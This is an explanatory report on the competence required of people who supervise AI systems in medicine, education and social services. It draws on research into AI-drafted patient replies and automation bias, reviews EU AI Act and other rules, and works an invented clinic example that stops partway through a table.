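# Competence requirements for people who supervise AI in medicine, education and social science

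## What supervising an AI system involves

A supervisor monitors an AI system and intervenes when its output could do harm, by correcting or rejecting the output or stopping the system. This work is called human oversight. AI systems now help hospitals read scans, schools grade essays, researchers code interviews and social services screen families. Organisations put supervisors in charge of these systems partly because laws such as the European Union's AI Act require them to appoint competent people.

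Answering patient messages is a good example of how doctors supervise an AI system. Many patients write to their clinic through a portal, a website or app tied to their health record. Olsen reported in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (2026) that the number of patient-written messages rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025. Some health systems now have an AI system draft replies, which the doctor then sends, edits or deletes.

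*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* prints an AI-generated draft beside the physician's reply. The 103-word draft contained a friendly line about a knee that had improved, a statement that no test results were available, and a suggestion that a painful elbow might need an x-ray or physical therapy, which could wait for an appointment. The draft ended with a notice that software had generated part of the message and that a named person had reviewed and edited it. The physician's reply was 59 words long.

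Whether such a notice is true depends on what the doctor does in the minute before sending the message. The doctor has to check whether this elbow can wait for the appointment, whether there are really no results, and what the draft left out. Omissions are probably the hardest to catch, because every sentence in the reply may be correct and the doctor has to consider what else it should say. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), which describes an automatic checker for replies to patients, found relatively more errors of subtle clinical reasoning when clinicians used drafts, including missed escalations of care and missing instructions on what to do if things got worse.

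Doctors still need to check AI-drafted replies to patients, even when the drafts improve. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from Epic, a large vendor of health-record software, with replies from two AI systems that an institution managed itself. On 51 selected messages, clinicians rated the institution's systems higher, mainly for completeness and empathy. They still had occasional concerns about the clinical recommendations, and the study concludes that a person must review replies before they go out.

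### Supervising and using

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, gives the fullest recent definition of oversight. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds when it makes harm less likely and less severe.

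Because oversight is "deliberate" in this account, someone has to assign people to it, train them and give them a place in the organisation. On a strict reading, a clinic that switches on automatic drafting and leaves its doctors to press send has users but no supervisors yet.

The framework separates the task (answering the patient, with all the software, people and rules involved) from the oversight of that task. "User" and "overseer" are roles, and one person can hold both. A radiologist uses an AI tool when she reads a scan with its help, and supervises it when she overrides a false finding and reports that the tool keeps making the same error. A doctor answering messages in the inbox can do both within a minute, using the system when she shortens a draft and supervising it when she checks the draft for a missed warning sign.

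The roles of user and supervisor can also conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human resources manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct an AI system's unfairness. The manager cannot fulfil both duties if the only remedy is to invite people who look weaker on paper. With patient messages, the conflict is over time, because a doctor saves time by changing little in an AI draft but sometimes has to change a lot to supervise it properly. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Burdick, who works on a messaging project there, relays physicians' estimate that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He adds that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a draft may lose time compared with writing from scratch.

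### Three layers of oversight

Supervising an AI system involves more than checking individual outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of supervision and work through several cases, with a template for documenting who does what. These cases include an AI tool that checks head scans for bleeding and other urgent findings, and one that scores recorded job interviews.

| Layer | Work | Who does it in radiology | Who does it in hiring |
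|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Check single outputs; override or ignore wrong ones before they do harm | Reporting radiologists | Hiring manager |
| Systemic | Watch performance across many cases; retrain, redesign, restrict or suspend the system | Senior radiologists, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Technician |
| Compliance | Enforce laws, contracts and professional standards | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Compliance officers |

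Some faults are visible from only one of these positions. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the electronic logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, about 80% of the total, which gave staff more to read. No doctor could have seen either figure from one inbox. Someone in the systemic layer also has to make repairs such as refining the instructions to the AI system, which raised use from 12% to 20%.

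For supervision to work, information has to pass between its layers. If a doctor deletes the same wrong sentence every morning and tells no one, she protects only her own patients.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define oversight. Sterz and colleagues treat monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions as duties a supervisor may have in addition to oversight. The 2026 framework, which shares two authors with that paper, counts much of this work as oversight. The broader definition seems more useful for questions of competence, because the person who reads the logs needs different skills from the person who reads the drafts and can fail just as badly.

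### Four conditions, and why skill covers only part of them

When does oversight in fact reduce risk? Sterz and colleagues answer that a supervisor has to meet four conditions together.

Knowledge of the situation, or epistemic access, means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. This knowledge need not be complete. Power to change the outcome means a real ability to alter the system or its effects. For a tool that recommends university applicants, it may be enough that the supervisor can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider that developed the system. A supervisor gains no power from a stop button that does not work, or from a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.

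Self-control means that the person can decide on an action and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep takes this ability away, and a dull job can too, for example if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so monotonous that any normal person's mind would wander. Fitting intentions mean that the supervisor wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone the system affects. A racist who supervises an admissions system and overwrites the high rankings of applicants of colour lacks fitting intentions, however much knowledge, power and self-control they have.

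On this account, knowledge, power and self-control together make someone morally responsible for the outcome. An organisation that withholds the power but keeps the supervisor's name on the form therefore assigns blame to someone who is not morally responsible. Gaube and colleagues also warn that individual supervisors can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or employers.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the four conditions. A competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, which makes her more likely to stay informed, stay attentive and use her powers well, but does not guarantee it. In Sterz and colleagues' chart of what helps and hinders the four conditions, subject expertise, meaning knowledge and skill in the field where the system operates, helps with knowledge and sometimes with power. The chart shows no effect of expertise on self-control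 or intentions. Training could in principle help with all four conditions. Time pressure harms knowledge and, in extreme cases, power. The chart is based on argument and earlier psychological research, and they acknowledge that parts of it still need testing.

A cardiologist with thirty years of practice and an inbox of sixty AI-drafted replies to clear before going home may read none of them properly. A colleague may read every draft and notice that the system keeps overlooking a drug interaction, but if nobody is responsible for receiving reports of the problem, she can only correct the replies one by one.

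An experiment suggests that lack of power also affects how knowledgeable supervisors feel. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This finding is about feelings, so it does not show that people without a choice would catch fewer errors.

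Intentions also depend partly on the employer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, argues that motivating and satisfying work could make the right intentions more likely. Bad job design can make them less likely. Sterz and colleagues mention people who override a system's output to feel needed. They also suggest that supervisors who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they could justify overriding it.

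### Three kinds of knowledge

A person can have one kind of relevant knowledge and lack the others. A doctor needs subject expertise to judge whether elbow pain can wait, and that expertise includes knowledge of the place as well as of medicine. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists answered 144 questions about cataract surgery, and much of their editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients there expected.

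System knowledge means knowing what a particular AI system is for, where it fails and how to stop it. The hiring case in Gaube and colleagues shows why subject expertise cannot replace this knowledge. The system transcribes a recorded interview and then scores the applicant's fit from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, and more of them when the applicant's first language is not English. These errors can lower the score. A hiring manager who is an excellent judge of applicants may still blame the applicant for a low score caused by poor sound, unless someone has explained how the system produces the score.

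AI literacy is a general understanding of how AI works, what it can do and what harm it can cause. A doctor with this understanding knows that fluent, kind prose is not evidence of accuracy, and a radiologist knows that a model's confidence score can be badly wrong. Knowing that a particular tool does poorly on scans blurred by movement or taken after surgery is system knowledge, which a general course will rarely cover.

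The mix of technical and subject expertise a supervisor needs depends on the layer of supervision. The technician in the hiring case needs training in technical benchmarks but fairly little skill at judging applicants. The radiologist at the screen needs expertise in reading head scans, an understanding of the tool's intended use and limits, and the ability to combine the two under time pressure.

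### Automation bias, hits and false alarms

Supervisors can have all three kinds of knowledge and still not use them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote a definition that describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". More reliable systems make the bias worse. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere, so the bias has little to do with laziness. If nothing bad follows for a while, the habit settles into what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

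Seeing the output first also affects what a person notices afterwards. A judge who has read a high risk score for a defendant becomes more alert to facts that agree with it. A draft reply may well similarly fix the doctor's attention on the topics it covers, which would help to explain the omissions. Sharma and colleagues saw automation bias among their ophthalmologists even though the drafts were mostly accurate. Doctors who told the AI system how to revise its draft had less work than those who edited the text themselves, but this introduced errors.

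Supervisors can also reject good work. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the supervisor gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. This can fail because a cue is hidden or because the supervisor misses or misreads it. The hit rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the supervisor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the supervisor flags or changes.

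Suppose 10 of 100 AI drafts contain a serious error. A doctor who catches 7 of the 10 and wrongly changes 18 of the 90 sound drafts has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. A doctor who sends every draft unchanged judges 90 of the 100 correctly but has a hit rate of zero. A doctor who rejects every draft catches all the errors but also rejects the 90 sound drafts, which makes the system pointless. Neither rate means much without the other, especially if the aim is for the person and the system together to do better than either would alone.

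*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that, in live pilots, clinicians seldom adopted the drafts and almost always had to edit them before sending. Researchers commonly measured how much of the text had changed. That measure doesn't show whether a doctor corrected the errors in a draft, because a doctor can replace half the words and still miss an error.

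### Who is fit to do this, and how would anyone know?

Gaube and colleagues list who is qualified as an open question. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two contrasting ways to test whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist to verify that the supervisor has been made aware of the tendency to overtrust AI and has received adequate training, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch supervisors at work for a set period and record whether they detect the faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

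Checklists cost little, but an organisation can pass one without its supervisors catching any errors. Observing supervisors gives evidence of whether they do, but it takes expertise and money, and the results may not carry over to another setting. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the observation after the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with empirical tests where the checklist leaves doubt.

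For a doctor who reviews AI-drafted replies in her inbox, a certificate from an AI course would satisfy one item on the checklist. Her hit rate (the share of faulty drafts she catches) and false-alarm rate (the share of sound drafts she wrongly flags) on realistic drafts would be much more informative, provided the test resembled the job. A test that gave her an hour in a quiet room to review ten drafts would show what she knows, but very little about what she catches at the end of a shift.

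## What laws, standards and professional bodies require of supervisors

Most of the main laws and professional rules on supervising AI require an organisation to appoint someone competent but let it decide what counts as competent. None of them sets a minimum hit rate for supervisors. The European Union has the most detailed rules, in its AI Act of 2024, which it amended in July 2026.

The Act's oversight rules cover "high-risk" AI systems, which the law singles out because they can seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The rules divide the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or school, which uses it.

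### Enabling supervisors and appointing them

Article 14 of the Act is about how providers design their systems. Under Article 14(4), a provider must supply the system in a form that enables its supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
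- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

This list is close to a job description for supervisors, but a provider complies by making it possible for them to do these things. For a tool that reads head scans, that might mean a manual explaining that the tool performs poorly on blurred images, a clear display of each finding and a button to dismiss it. Article 14 doesn't require the provider to check whether the radiologist has read the manual. Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since knowing about the bias does not prevent it.

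Spain's agency for the supervision of AI adds subject expertise, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not list, in its guide to the article (AESIA, 2025). The agency reasons that supervisors must have proper training in the process the system supports because they evaluate the output and make the final decision.

Article 14(5) is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate. The rule could apply in schools, since the European Commission says that a system that watches pupils in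 corridors and the cafeteria for signs of bullying might qualify as remote biometric identification.

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, given in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Act defines none of these terms, but it lists competence and training separately, so completing a course should not be enough if the person still can't do the job. Authority corresponds to the power to change the outcome, one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Support could plausibly cover time, staffing and technical help. On that reading, expecting a supervisor to get through sixty drafts before going home would be a legal problem as well as a practical one.

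Other parts of Article 26 implicitly require a good deal of skill. Deployers must monitor the system and, if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. A hospital can do this only if someone there can recognise the risk. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and these may show how often supervisors changed its output. Under Article 26(3), deployers are otherwise free to organise oversight as they like.

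In *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) conclude that Article 26(2) in practice requires staff with enough AI literacy, because clinicians cannot override a system they don't understand. They put the maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on high-risk AI at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. They also cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act.

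### A weaker duty on AI literacy, and later dates

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act required providers and deployers of AI systems to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The article applies whether or not a system is high-risk, so it covers a clinic whose doctors only edit AI-drafted replies to patients.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that duty on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff. They must still consider what the staff already know, where the staff will use the system and on whom. But under the new Article 4, they need not guarantee any specific level of AI literacy for any individual. The legislators reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies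 in particular.

Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, takes this to mean that organisations should document their training and awareness programmes but need not certify anyone's competence. The firm adds that Article 26(2) still sets more specific requirements for high-risk systems. The wording supports this, because the exemption refers only to the obligation in Article 4. A hospital therefore cannot cite the lack of a guaranteed literacy level when an inspector asks whether a radiologist is competent to supervise a high-risk tool.

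Inspectors cannot ask that yet, because the same regulation postponed Articles 14 and 26. For the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including several in education, the articles will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

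For systems already on the market before those dates, the high-risk rules will apply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and the provider may keep selling units of the same model. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged scan-reading tool for years without any duty under Article 26(2). Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

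### Which medical and educational systems count as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs approval from a notified body, an independent assessor. EU law sorts devices by risk from class I to class III. A lawyer quoted in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* says the high-risk category covers roughly class IIa and above, plus most laboratory tests. This includes software that analyses scans to flag or diagnose disease.

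The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), guidance on how the AI Act and the device laws fit together, makes an exception for devices that a hospital builds for its own use under the in-house rule. These devices need no notified body, so they are not high-risk on this route. The duty to appoint competent supervisors can therefore apply to a tool the hospital buys but not to a similar one it builds. Whether software that drafts replies to patients is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, and a tool meant only to save typing probably isn't one.

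In education, whether an AI system is classified as high-risk depends on how its output is used. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, classify systems as high-risk if they grade work counting towards a final mark, decide on admissions, place students in course levels or watch for cheating during exams. Their examples of systems that are not high-risk include a pronunciation tool that only students use and a calculator that averages marks a teacher has already given. A learning assistant that writes progress reports becomes high-risk if teachers use the reports when they set grades at the end of term.

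Some of these distinctions look doubtful from the point of view of supervision. Under the draft, software that flags a student for suspicious behaviour in an online exam is high-risk, but an AI system that a human proctor uses to confirm an existing suspicion is exempt, because it improves the result of something a person has already done. Yet a proctor who already suspects a student is probably ready to believe a report that supports the suspicion. I expect this proctor to need at least as much training in automation bias as one who starts from the software's alert.

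A deployer cannot avoid the high-risk rules by putting a person in charge. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the draft guidelines class a system the same way whether or not a person takes part in the decision. The Act covers social services where authorities use AI to assess eligibility for essential public benefits. Annex III does not list the coding of research interviews.

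### Medical devices could drop out again

Regulation 2026/1744 also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for medical devices and certain other products, if the product's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so device makers might follow device law in place of parts of Article 14, while hospitals would still have to assign competent supervisors. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the details.

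A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 goes much further. It would move the medical device laws to Section B of the Act's Annex I. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements do not apply to products in Section B unless the Commission later passes an act that applies specific ones. Article 26(2) would then no longer bind a hospital that uses an AI device.

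The European Parliament had favoured something similar during the negotiations on the 2026 amendment. The member states' governments insisted on keeping both sets of rules and prevailed, according to the *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the device industry's association. The issue is now being debated in the revision of the device laws. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026), after which Parliament and the governments must agree on a text. The duty in Article 26(2) may therefore be removed before it ever applies, which is a risk for any hospital that bases its supervision policy on that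 article alone.

### Draft standards and the Spanish guide

Technical standards could fill in what the Act leaves open. The one on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, so nobody can rely on it to show compliance. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026).

The contents list from DIN has clauses on training material for supervisors, overload, reviewing who is assigned to oversight, and testing for automation bias. The only heading on the competency of reviewers is in the part on remote biometric identification, where the Act already requires two competent people. For a radiologist or a teacher, the clause on automation bias may be the most useful, since testing for it requires observing what people do with wrong outputs.

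An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in preparation. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft whose public enquiry ran until 16 February 2026. Its title describes it as guidance for human oversight, so it would advise organisations rather than set requirements.

AESIA's guide, dated 10 December 2025, has no legal force, but it is more concrete than the two standards seem likely to be, judging by their titles. The agency recommends training everyone who works with a high-risk system and evaluating what they have learned, with special attention whenever a new version arrives. It also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs. In one example, an AI system for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose.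 In another, an official who awards aid to families has to catch an amount that doesn't fit a family's income and needs.

Providers would build this mode, and deployers would use it before launch and in training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because someone could act on a planted error in live use. This restriction is sensible for insulin doses, but people in a test environment may well suspect that some outputs are wrong and check more carefully than they would at work.

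### Data protection law and "meaningful" involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, that involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

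The EU's Court of Justice made the limits on automated decisions harder to evade in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, which concerned a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score when they accept or refuse a customer. The same reasoning could apply to a risk score for families if caseworkers nearly always follow it.

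Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. In its guidance on AI, the UK's data protection regulator expects reviewers to weigh up the recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority and competence to go against it.

These tests require no credential or course. They assess what the person actually did, so they come closer to measuring demonstrated ability than most of the AI Act does. But the evidence can be ambiguous. A reviewer who changes nothing in a year may be approving everything without reading it, or may be carefully checking a very good system. To tell which, an organisation would need to know how the reviewer handles wrong outputs.

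### Doctors, software and exam marking

Professional rules tend to specify who is responsible. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors in the United States, issued a policy on AI in April 2024. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, quotes the Federation's statement that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and should be accountable for any resulting harm. Under the policy, doctors must interpret the output and justify their decisions even when they cannot explain how a complex system reached its recommendation.

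This rule relies on the ordinary medical licence. Ashoo, a physician, doubts that the licence is enough and cites a 2026 study in which junior clinicians caught only 15.8% of the false statements in AI-generated medical information. The study used simulated cases and provides little evidence about experienced doctors, but it does show that making a person responsible for errors doesn't guarantee that the person can find them.

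The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, not the doctors who use it. Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, recommends explaining the software's intended use, data and logic in plain language. The agency also doubts that clinicians can review advice independently when a decision is urgent. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption. Much like Article 14, the review condition concerns what the software lets a clinician do, and nobody has to show that a particular clinician is able to review the recommendations.

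In England, the exams regulator Ofqual said in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of students' work would not comply with its rules, which require human judgement. Similarly, the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the large exam boards, lets teachers use an AI tool to mark coursework, but they must look at the work themselves and remain responsible for the mark. The Department for Education also holds staff and their school responsible for the documents they produce with AI. None of the three requires teachers to be tested on whether they notice when an AI tool has marked an essay wrongly.

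| Rule | What it demands of the supervisor | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Training or similar measures, with no set level | In force |
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Nothing directly; the provider must make oversight possible | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Two people with competence, training and authority | Applies from December 2027 |
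| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Competence, training and authority, with no set credential or test | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AESIA guide | Training, an evaluation and a test with deliberate errors | Published, not binding |
| GDPR and UK law | Competence and authority to change the decision | In force |
| US medical boards' policy | A responsible, licensed physician | Policy since 2024 |
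| FDA guidance | Nothing directly; the software must allow independent review | Revised in January 2026 |
| English exam rules | A human marker who is responsible for the mark | In force |

### Should the law define "necessary competence"?

There are good reasons to leave the term open. The doctor who approves insulin doses and the teacher who checks essay grades need different subject expertise and different system knowledge, and no single definition could cover both in much detail. A general certificate would mostly cover AI literacy, the part least specific to the system being supervised. It would also become outdated, because new versions of the software can fail in new ways. Professions already examine their members' subject expertise. A detailed legal standard would also impose costs on small clinics and schools, a concern that led the EU to soften Article 4.

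One objection to Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act is that it leaves competence undefined, so a hospital manager cannot tell whether a two-hour course is enough, and neither can an inspector. Both are likely to settle for what is easiest to document, such as attendance, which is a poor guide to ability. Ashoo describes a randomised trial, published in April 2026, among physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Those who received error-prone advice from a language model reached 76% accuracy, against 90% in the control group. An undefined standard also exposes the supervisor to blame if something goes wrong, because the employer can point to the training record and the regulator can point to the supervisor's signature.

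The Commission may narrow the gap through the guidelines that the amended Act requires it to issue on applying Articles 14 and 26. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported in May that guidance on compliance would follow that on classification.

The EU was probably right not to prescribe a credential, but leaving open what evidence a deployer should hold is harder to defend. The law could require each deployer to write down what its supervisors must be able to do with a particular system and keep a record showing that they can. A small school could meet this rule by spending an afternoon testing a teacher on a dozen graded essays, some deliberately misgraded.

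## How to define the supervisory task and write competence criteria

Competence criteria for a supervisor should be based on the errors the AI system can make. An organisation should describe the task, list the harmful errors, work out whether anyone could catch each one in the time available, and only then write down what the supervisor must be able to do. Organisations that start from the person tend to list good qualities, such as critical thinking, which nobody can check and which may have little to do with how the system fails.

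This section uses an invented clinic as its example. One of the clinic's family doctors receives 60 messages from patients each working day. An AI system drafts a reply to each, using the message, the patient's medication list and the note on the last visit. The system has no access to letters from other hospitals. The doctor sees the message and the draft side by side, but has to open the rest of the record in a second window. The clinic gives her 90 minutes a day for the inbox.

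### Describing the task

The template that Gaube and colleagues provide for documenting oversight suits this step. Whoever fills it in describes the task, the oversight of that task, and the process by which supervisors monitor the system, assess risks, decide and intervene. There are separate entries for the real-time, systemic and compliance layers, and an organisation can leave out any layer it has no responsibility for. The clinic's entries for the real-time layer might look like this:

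| Part of the template | The clinic's entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer patients' messages accurately and in time |
| AI system | Drafts replies; has no access to letters from other hospitals |
| People doing the task | Family doctor, who can send, edit or delete a draft |
| Organisation | 60 messages and 90 minutes a day; a nurse on duty until evening |
| Goal of oversight | No harmful reply goes out and no emergency waits |
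| Oversight tools | The record in a second window; a button for reporting bad drafts |
| Supervisor | The same family doctor |
| Process | Read, check against the record, then send, correct, ask or phone |

Filling in the template is useful mainly because it exposes gaps. In the hiring case, Gaube and colleagues noticed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave it to the other. Similarly, in the clinic, either the doctor or the nurse could phone a patient who describes chest pain, but nobody has decided which of them should do it.

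The template is less helpful for writing the criteria. It has a line for the supervisors' abilities, where Gaube and colleagues list, among other things, the "ability to recognise AI failure modes" for radiologists. An assessor could not tell from this phrase which failures to show a radiologist or how many the radiologist must recognise.

### Listing the harmful errors

Experts can name many errors from memory, but they will miss some. For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, physicians and researchers first listed 37 types of error in AI-drafted replies. A language model then reviewed 1,000 drafts, each with the patient's message and the clinician's final reply, and proposed 13 more. A physician reorganised the list and expanded it to 59 types, covering clinical reasoning, communication, accessibility, bias and privacy. A clinic can do this on a small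 scale by comparing a hundred of its own drafts with the replies its doctors sent.

A physician examined 100 of the Stanford drafts and found errors of clinical reasoning in 54 and errors of communication in 16. The researchers had picked half of these drafts because an automated checker had flagged them, so errors are less common among the drafts overall than in this sample. The results still suggest that a clinic should worry about medical content before tone.

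Nobody could write useful criteria for 59 types of error, so the clinic has to choose the few that could seriously hurt someone. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review that covers drafted messages among other uses, names urgency, treatment instructions and warning symptoms among the points that need particular attention. The clinic settles on these errors:

- **Wrong dose.** The draft tells a patient to take a painkiller twice as often as his prescription allows.
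- **Fact missing from the record.** A patient with a sore elbow asks whether he can take ibuprofen, and the draft approves. Another hospital put him on a blood thinner last week, which makes ibuprofen dangerous, but its letter has not arrived.
- **Missed emergency.** A patient writes that her chest has felt tight since the morning and asks to move her appointment. The draft offers her a slot on Thursday.

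### Could anyone catch these errors?

For each error, the clinic has to ask what evidence would reveal it, whether the doctor can see that evidence, how long checking takes, and what she can do if she finds the error.

| Error | Evidence | Can the doctor see it? | Time to check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Medication list | Yes, in the second window | 60 seconds | Correct the dose |
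| Fact missing from the record | The patient's own knowledge; sometimes a hint in the message | Only the hint | 90 seconds | Ask the patient before advising |
| Missed emergency | The patient's message | Yes, once she opens it | 20 seconds | Phone the patient or call for help |

According to Gaube and colleagues, supervisors can monitor only if the relevant information is available to them, they notice it, and they interpret it correctly. To intervene, supervisors must also be able to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. Different conditions tend to fail for each of the clinic's three errors.

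When a draft contains a wrong dose, the doctor can check it against the medication list in a second window, and most doctors would interpret the list correctly. If they miss the error, it is probably because a wrong dose looks much like a right one and nothing prompts them to open that window. Displaying the list beside the draft would probably help more than a training course.

A supervisor who looks at the wider context can also change advice that seems sound by itself. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of a Dutch-language system, includes a draft that advised a patient with norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician saw that the sample was for calprotectin, a marker of bowel inflammation, so the clinician's reply advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the value was high.

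A fact missing from the record is much harder to catch, because it isn't on any screen in the clinic. The doctor's only clue may be that the patient says "since I got out of hospital" and there is no matching hospital letter. She then has to ask him what else he is taking. Similarly, in the insulin pump case in Gaube and colleagues, a user who doubts the pump's recommendation can prick a finger to get a fresh blood glucose reading before deciding. Supervisors therefore need to know how to obtain evidence as well as how to judge it.

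If the patient's message contains no hint of the blood thinner, even an excellent doctor could miss it, and a criterion that blames her for this would be unfair. The clinic should instead change the process, for example by asking every patient what other medicines they take before recommending a new one.

When an emergency is missed, the message contains all the evidence, and the doctor can read it in 20 seconds. But if she only opens the inbox at five o'clock, a message about chest pain may have been waiting since nine. The clinic needs someone to check new messages several times a day, because a criterion about the doctor's medical knowledge would not prevent this delay.

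Real messages can also be harder to interpret than textbook cases. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three physicians judged 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The physicians found a hazard in 8.2% of the messages, counting mental health and substance use as well as physical emergencies. Colloquial language appeared in 59% of the messages, compared with 20% of the scenarios physicians wrote for comparison.

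Software could screen the clinic's messages for emergencies, but it would probably miss some. One tool that Basu and colleagues tested caught 85.5% of hazards and missed 12, even though it raised an alert on 729 of every 1,000 messages. If half of the clinic's 60 daily messages contain a clinical question, the tool would flag about 22 of those 30 and save the doctor from reading eight short messages a day. At the same rate of misses, it would miss a dozen hazards in about seven weeks.

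The clinic might do better than that, since the patients in the study visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid generally. Newer models have also replaced the ones the researchers tested. Still, the clinic would need much stronger evidence before letting anyone skip messages a tool had not flagged.

### Is there enough time in the day?

The clinic can now add up the doctor's work. The counts and times below are invented, but a real clinic could measure its own in a morning with a stopwatch. Three urgent cases is roughly the number to expect in 30 clinical messages, given the hazard rate in Basu and colleagues.

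| Work | Messages | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the patient's message for warning signs | 60 | 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Read the draft | 60 | 20 seconds | 20 minutes |
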